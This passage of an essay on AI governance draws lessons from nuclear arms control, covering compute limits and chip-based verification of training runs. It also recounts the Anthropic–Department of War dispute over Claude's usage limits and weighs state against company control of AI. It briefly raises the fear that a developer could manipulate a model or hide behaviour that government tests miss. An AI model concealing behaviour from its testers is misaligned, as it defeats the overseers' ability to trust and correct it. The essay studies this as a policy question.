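This is one case, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American. But later events support the point about equality. By about 1970 the two countries' nuclear forces were roughly equal, and in 1972 they agreed to limit them. By then there were thousands of weapons to limit, nearly all of which an agreement in 1946 could have prevented.

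### The Nonproliferation Treaty

The Nonproliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had a more modest aim. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, although they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they could expect help with peaceful nuclear technology.

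Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten countries that have not committed by treaty to forgo nuclear weapons. Five are the recognised nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated and left. The tenth, South Sudan, has no nuclear weapons.

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were five or six in 1970, depending on whether you count Israel, and there are nine now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the warheads the Soviet Union had left on their territory.

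The treaty only partly explains why fewer countries built a bomb than Kennedy's figures suggested. He meant them as a warning of what might happen if diplomacy failed, not as a neutral forecast. Most countries that joined didn't want a bomb, or had already decided that it would cost too much. Sweden, which had the skills to build one, had given up the idea before it ratified the treaty. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan worked secretly towards a bomb in the 1970s, the United States made them stop by threatening to withdraw its support. Taiwan had already joined the treaty by then, as had Iraq and Libya when they tried to build a bomb.

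The treaty probably helped most with countries that would have built a bomb only if a neighbour did. Inspectors could reassure each country that its neighbour was keeping its promise. Argentina and Brazil got this reassurance by agreeing in 1991 to inspect each other, and joined the treaty later. Alliances and cost seem to explain why many countries stopped trying to build a bomb or never started, while inspections made it safer for them to remain without one.

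The treaty stopped most other countries from building nuclear weapons but hardly restrained those that already had them. For AI, this makes it a good precedent for keeping a dangerous capability from more governments, but a poor one for persuading the United States and China to hold back. The comparison is also limited because bomb material has stayed expensive, whereas any given AI capability gets cheaper every year.

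### What has made restraint possible

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* covers a wider range of attempts to control weapons, from the medieval crossbow to the cluster bomb.

| Weapon | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas before 1914 | No gas from projectiles | Germany released it from canisters instead |
| Submarines | Surface, warn merchant ships and rescue their crews | Germany tried to comply, but surfaced submarines were easy targets |
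| Bombing of cities, 1939–40 | Informal restraint by Britain and Germany | It collapsed after German bombers hit London by mistake |
| Long-range missiles | Detailed US–Soviet limits | The limits mostly held, and each side could check by satellite |
| Blinding lasers | A ban before armies relied on them | Successful so far |

Lamberth and Scharre conclude that governments want to control a weapon when it seems horrible or destabilising and is not very useful. Armies gave up bullets that leave glass in the body because ordinary bullets work just as well. The same reasoning helps explain why most states gave up gas while the nuclear powers kept their bombs, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas.

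Whether control is feasible also depends on how clear the rule is, whether governments can make their own forces obey it, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many countries have to agree. Simple bans have worked better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. Fear that an enemy will respond in kind matters more. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other.

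The claim that bans succeed when a weapon is not very useful is somewhat circular, because people can decide after a ban has succeeded that the weapon was never worth much. The missile treaties are also a partial exception, since they limited the most valuable weapons either side had. Each side preferred an equal limit to an expensive race. A weapon's value is therefore a smaller obstacle when both sides accept equal limits.

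### Two possible limits on AI

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. If all the nuclear powers agreed to this rule, they would give up very little, because few leaders want to delegate that decision and an accidental launch would be a disaster for everyone. Only nine countries would have to agree, and they already control their nuclear forces tightly. The rule is fairly clear, though an officer with three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation may have little chance to judge it. Verification is the weak point because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, an adversary couldn't observe AI's role in nuclear command. But a country would gain so little by cheating that the rule might survive without inspections.

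A much broader limit would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. This rule would be easier to check because, on the earlier example's assumptions, such a run would need about 2.9 million H100 chips for 100 days. The chips would draw 3.7 gigawatts before cooling, about the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. A secret site with 29,000 chips would need 27 years to finish the same run. The rule is also clear, and few countries could break it soon.

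The broad limit is easier to verify than the narrow one, but both countries would find it much harder to accept because they would be giving up something they want very much. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons become less valuable to a country once it has enough to retaliate after any attack, and they see no such point for AI. If a better model is always worth having, a country that cheats could gain a large and lasting advantage, so its rivals would need strong evidence that it wasn't cheating.

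### Can chips solve the verification problem?

Lamberth and Scharre are pessimistic about inspecting AI in weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could examine its software, but its owner could change it as soon as they left, in far less time than it takes to build a missile. Lamberth and Scharre suggest installing devices that would report any change to the software, or building the approved code permanently into the hardware. But under constant monitoring, if an army made a harmless update on the eve of a conflict, its rivals might think it was breaking the agreement.

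Baker is more hopeful, but is writing about rules on training. Baker draws on a design by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit. Roughly, the chips training a model would occasionally store a fingerprint of its weights, and the developer would later give inspectors a record of how it trained the model. The inspectors would take a sample of chips, repeat small parts of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints. They would also keep a register of chips, so that nobody could do the forbidden training on chips the inspectors don't know about.

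Baker thinks such a system could become about as manageable as nuclear inspections if governments prepare for it. Engineers would have to develop affordable methods that protect companies' secrets, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could expand later. The best nuclear systems grew this way. International inspectors at first covered only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted visits to their medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. The superpowers even told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is at least as sensitive as the address of a data centre. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

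The strongest nuclear verification systems also have a good record, with no known major failures by 2023. That is somewhat reassuring, but there had been only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record leaves out any violations that inspectors missed.

These two views conflict less than they seem to. An army can change a drone's software in minutes, but training a frontier model takes months and a huge number of chips. Inspectors are therefore much more likely to be able to check how much computing a developer used than what a finished system will do. Lamberth and Scharre accept this, and suggest that restricting large-scale computing could work even if some chips escaped the controls, because cheating would require so many of them.

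Baker's approach still has serious problems. Chips sold without the necessary mechanisms will stay in use for years. The Chinese government would have good reason to distrust an American chip that reports on its user, so both countries' engineers would need access to the design. And the system would protect people only from capabilities that still need large training runs.

### No Hiroshima

The diplomats of 1946 had all seen what an atomic bomb does to a city. Zaidi and Dafoe think this and the experience of a terrible war helped a very radical plan get a serious hearing. AI has produced nothing comparable. Thousands of new software vulnerabilities may alarm an engineer, but they aren't visible the way a ruined city is.

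It isn't clear that such a shock would lead to an agreement. Hiroshima also made Stalin speed up the Soviet bomb project. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the bomb's secret, although 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long. Hiroshima showed what one country could do to its enemies, so other countries wanted the same power. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, frightened both superpowers at once, and within a year they had set up a hotline and agreed to stop most nuclear tests. An AI disaster would probably do more for cooperation if, like the missile crisis, it threatened both rivals, for example by causing an epidemic that endangered Americans and Chinese equally.

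Countries have occasionally agreed to limit weapons without a disaster to prompt them. Lamberth and Scharre mention the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons on the seabed, which governments accepted before their armed forces depended on either weapon. Governments may still be able to do this for particular uses of AI, but it is too late for AI as a whole.

### Where the United States and China stand

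Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese statement calls it AI. If the two governments can't agree on a name, they will probably also struggle to agree on which models to forbid.

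The summit between Trump and Xi produced no binding agreement on AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Xi's phrase commits China to nothing specific, although it sounds stricter than Trump's.

The next talks were due in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a channel through which each government could quickly alert the other if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that in the middle of that month nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

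Such a channel is worth having even though it doesn't limit anything. If thieves stole an American model and used it to attack Chinese hospitals, both governments would want to establish quickly that the attack was not an act of war. Lamberth and Scharre recommend starting with modest agreements like this because arms control has often built on earlier successes.

A larger agreement would run into Wallace's objection again. Suppose the first step were a complete register of AI chips. China would have to reveal how many it had smuggled in and how many it could make, while the United States would reveal much less that China didn't already know. The United States could then use the information to tighten its export controls and abandon the talks. To make the exchange fairer, both countries could give their registers to a neutral body on the same day, and the United States could relax some chip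 controls each time inspectors confirmed that China's register was accurate.

That would require the United States to give up part of its lead, which its chip policy is meant to preserve. If Chinese developers catch up anyway, equal limits will be easier to accept, as they were for the superpowers by 1972.

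## Is the state a safer holder than a company?

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would give both governments more power over their own AI companies. People who fear those companies may welcome that, but governments have misused dangerous technology too, often in secret. The American government has a mixed record with atomic energy, which it kept almost entirely to itself for several years after the Second World War.

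### The atomic monopoly

When the war ended, the US Army ran the country's atomic program. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers stay in charge. Many Manhattan Project scientists were tired of army security rules and lobbied against it, and Congress passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. The resulting Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of the program to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission owned the plants that made bomb material, the material itself and, at first, the bombs. Companies still did much of the work. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, under contract.

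Congress loosened the monopoly in two steps. In 1954, hoping for cheap atomic electricity, it let companies own reactors under licence, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 it let companies own the fuel too. The government kept the weapons and the secret data about them.

No company has ever owned an atomic bomb, and as far as anyone knows nobody has set one off without authority, which is what the monopoly's supporters most wanted. State ownership is only part of the reason, because a private bomb-maker would have struggled to get the uranium anyway. The monopoly didn't keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained the design before the commission existed.

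A drawback of state control was secrecy that protected officials as well as the country. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working first for the Manhattan Project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body gets rid of it. Hardly any of the patients knew what they were being given. In April 1947 a commission official, Colonel O. G. Haywood, wrote that the commission should keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Most Americans heard about the injections only in 1993, when the newspaper reporter Eileen Welsome identified some of the patients.

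Companies also hide embarrassing research, as cigarette makers did for decades, but cigarette makers had no legal power to make their research secret, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Congress had a special committee to oversee the commission, but the committee met mostly in private and became one of atomic energy's strongest promoters.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the summer of 2024 the Biden administration agreed to use Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, for classified work, and accepted limits on what the military could do with it. Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan, told EconTalk (2026) that the new administration kept very similar limits when it enlarged the contract in 2025. That autumn a newly confirmed Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, reviewed the contract and decided that the department could not accept the limits.

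The department wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its limits but refused to drop two. The first ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision, because Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for it. The second ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and Ball explains that the main obstacle to using them on everybody was the time analysts needed to read them, an obstacle AI removes. Both limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither see nor block what the department asked Claude to do.

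On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Dario Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company three days to agree to the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep out saboteurs, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second implies that they can't do without it.

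Amodei, who had already offered to help the department move to another supplier, refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Stratechery pointed out that Anthropic relies on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have military contracts. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that evening.

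Hegseth's formal designation of 3 March was narrower than his announcement. It barred Claude from the department's sensitive systems and from contractors' work on them. Michael's memo justifying the designation had called Anthropic "hostile", but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said they were "very close here".

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had relied entirely on Michael's four-page memo and had since backed away from its main point, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after installing it. That left only the department's distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished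 Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about sabotage to a contract dispute. She added that the department was free to buy its AI from another company.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government, and in April it refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" against judicial interference with the military's supply of AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

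The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The department therefore didn't have to show in the Washington case that Anthropic was an adversary.

For now the department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since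 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Depending on a supplier

Even some of Anthropic's defenders accept the department's basic complaint. Dwarkesh Patel says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned the deal down. He imagines Elon Musk offering the military his Starlink satellites, but reserving the right to cancel if he decides the military is using them in a war Congress hasn't authorised. An army can't rely on a network that one businessman may switch off during a battle, even if his condition sounds reasonable.

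Two incidents had made the department more nervous. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the military to call them for permission if it needed an exception to the limits. Then, after American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, a military contractor. The executive took this as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had objected.

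Anthropic answered that it had no switch. Once the department has installed a model, the company can't reach or change it, and the department tests every new version before using it. Katsas identified the weak point in this answer at a hearing in May. He said that AI in three months' time "will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The department therefore also depends on the next model, which Anthropic trains, and tests might miss something that the developer wanted to hide.

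But the department would have the same problem with any supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models. A fear of dependence is a good reason to buy from several companies, or to avoid Anthropic, but it doesn't justify telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. Soon after Hegseth's announcement, Lawfare similarly concluded that the designation went beyond what the law allowed, though it accepted that the government had real concerns about Claude's reliability as a product from Anthropic.

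Ball objects most to the punishment. He concedes that the department could reasonably ask for all lawful uses, but he thinks a government that sets out to destroy a company for refusing its terms has committed "a kind of usurpation of private property". He also sees a commercial cost. Foreign customers are wary of Chinese technology companies because they assume those companies serve the Chinese military, and they trust Microsoft partly because it is separate from the American government.

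Patel thinks such threats may eventually fail. If Claude helps to write and run most companies' products, a contractor that has to choose between Claude and the Pentagon might give up the Pentagon, which provides only a small part of its revenue. This would help Anthropic stay independent, but it would not reassure people who worry that AI companies will become too powerful for the state to overrule.

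### Elected leaders and single individuals

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, defends the department on democratic grounds in remarks quoted by Stratechery. He argues that a limit such as "no autonomous weapons, except for defence" is harder to apply than it looks. For example, if a ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles while the ship is taking part in an attack, someone has to decide whether that counts as defence. Whoever decides such questions is making military policy, and Luckey thinks voters should be able to remove them.

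He is right that a company's chief executive shouldn't be answering them in the middle of a war. But two elected administrations, one from each party, had agreed to Anthropic's limits in advance. Governments often bind themselves by contract without ceasing to be democratic. Wiblin (2026) suggests that a far-sighted secretary of defence might welcome such limits, because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor. Wiblin also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say that the military should use AI however it wants. A poll can't settle who should decide, but this one counts against an argument that appeals to the voters.

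The phrase "all lawful uses" also lets officials decide what is lawful until a court stops them. Patel recalls that after 2001 the NSA, part of the Department of War, had permission to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency took this to cover practically all phone records in America and collected them for years with a secret court's approval.

Even when elected leaders control a weapon, that control may rest with one person. Gibbons observes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere on Earth. This arrangement began as a restraint on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told the army to drop no more atomic bombs without his permission, and later presidents kept that authority. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require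 more than one person to agree to a launch.

Gibbons compares the president's position with that of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, each of whom can make a consequential decision to release a model. A release isn't much like a missile launch, because its harm comes later and through other people. But the comparison is still useful. If the problem is that one person decides, giving the decision to a president instead of a chief executive doesn't solve it.

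### Rules, access and ownership

After the designation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has spent years calling for more oversight, replies that it is not hypocritical to want the government to have a power and to object when it abuses that power. You can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

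Wiblin's reply refutes the charge of hypocrisy. But the fire chief could demand the bribes only because he had the power to close streets, so people who ask for such a power should consider who will hold it next.

Patel argues against AI regulation on the grounds that terms such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that they hand "a power hungry leader a fully loaded bazooka". A government could call a model manipulative because it criticised tariffs, or dangerous because it refused to help with surveillance. Even a narrow list of risks could be misused. Amodei would let the government block models for only four dangers, but one is loss of human control, and an official might claim that a model trained to refuse illegal orders was out of control.

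The supply-chain designation supports Patel's warning, because officials used a power meant for saboteurs against a company that had criticised them. It also shows that a legal definition can help. Lin could rule against the government in California partly because Congress had defined a supply-chain risk. Patel admits that some regulation is probably inevitable, and that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a would-be despot couldn't use.

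Andreessen's phrase "government control" covers three different things:

- **Rules that bind firms.** A company owns and runs its models, but the law may require tests, reports or permission to release them.
- **State access.** Officials use a company's models, either under a contract or because the law compels the company to provide them.
- **State ownership.** The government owns the models and decides what happens to them, though it may hire companies to build them.

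Anthropic and the department disagreed about access. The department didn't ask for safer models or propose to own any. Someone could consistently want strict testing and oppose everything the department did, or want the army to have the best AI and oppose testing.

| | Rules that bind firms | State access | State ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by officials | They can punish critics or favour friends | They can spy on or repress people, unless suppliers or laws stop them | The same, with no supplier to refuse |
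| Misuse by executives | Harder, if the rules cover what firms do internally | Still possible, but the state has similar tools | Executives lose control, except as contractors |
| Accident | An outsider can inspect | Little change | The owner may inspect itself |
| Accountability | Firms can sue, and courts can publish what they find | Depends on contracts that are often secret | Voters can remove the government, if they find out |

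Officials can misuse AI without owning it. Patel calculates that for about $30 billion a year, existing AI models could examine a picture from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras every ten seconds. He expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the cost to $30 million after three years. A contract like Anthropic's can delay this kind of surveillance, but only a law against it would cover every model the government might use.

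State ownership would still make abuse easier to hide. If the department had built Claude itself, its engineers might have raised the same two objections, but secrecy laws could have kept them from telling anyone. The public learned about the dispute because Anthropic had its own lawyers and could talk to the press.

Government ownership looks like the strongest protection against misuse by executives, though General Electric's role at Hanford shows that a government may own a technology and still need a company to run it. Government access to the company's models also offers protection, because an army with equally good models has less reason to fear the company. That works only while the company keeps supplying its best models, so a government that relied on access would need a way to know what the company was holding back.

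The atomic record is most useful on accidents, because the United States has had both state plants and licensed private ones. In December 1949, staff at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium plants. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.) People living downwind found out in 1986. In 1979, a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted and released around 15 curies of the same kind of iodine, about a five-hundredth as much. The public heard about it the same day, a presidential commission published its findings within seven months, and the regulator kept the undamaged reactor next door shut for six years.

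The comparison is a little unfair to the state, since Hanford was a weapons plant from the 1940s and Three Mile Island had a strong containment building. But engineering explains little of why people waited longer for the truth about Hanford. The Atomic Energy Commission was Hanford's owner, customer and safety inspector. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, largely because it was supposed to both promote and regulate atomic power, and gave regulation to a separate agency. A government that owned frontier AI would also have to put regulation in a separate agency from the start, and let its inspectors publish what they found.

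### Checks on both

Amodei thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted alone with AI, and he mentions the East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army. The company's history also supports his distrust of governments. After a large rebellion, the British government took over the company's territories in 1858, and it was no more answerable to Indians than the company had been.

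He would restrain the state mainly by law. Autonomous weapons would have to obey court orders and legislation as well as commanders, perhaps with a judge or legal panel able to switch them off, and the government could never use fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Agencies could no longer get around privacy law by buying people's data for mass analysis. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's. A small company that officials had labelled a security risk could then respond without needing a legal budget like Anthropic's.

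These proposals address the abuses that ownership would make easier, but they rely on the government obeying courts. A judge's off switch is useless if the weapon's commanders can disconnect it, so engineers would have to build it in a way that outsiders could check.

For companies, Amodei wants outside regulation and more separation of power than most firms have. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body supposed to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic designed the trust itself, so outsiders have good reason to reserve judgement until it has blocked something the company's executives and investors badly wanted to do.
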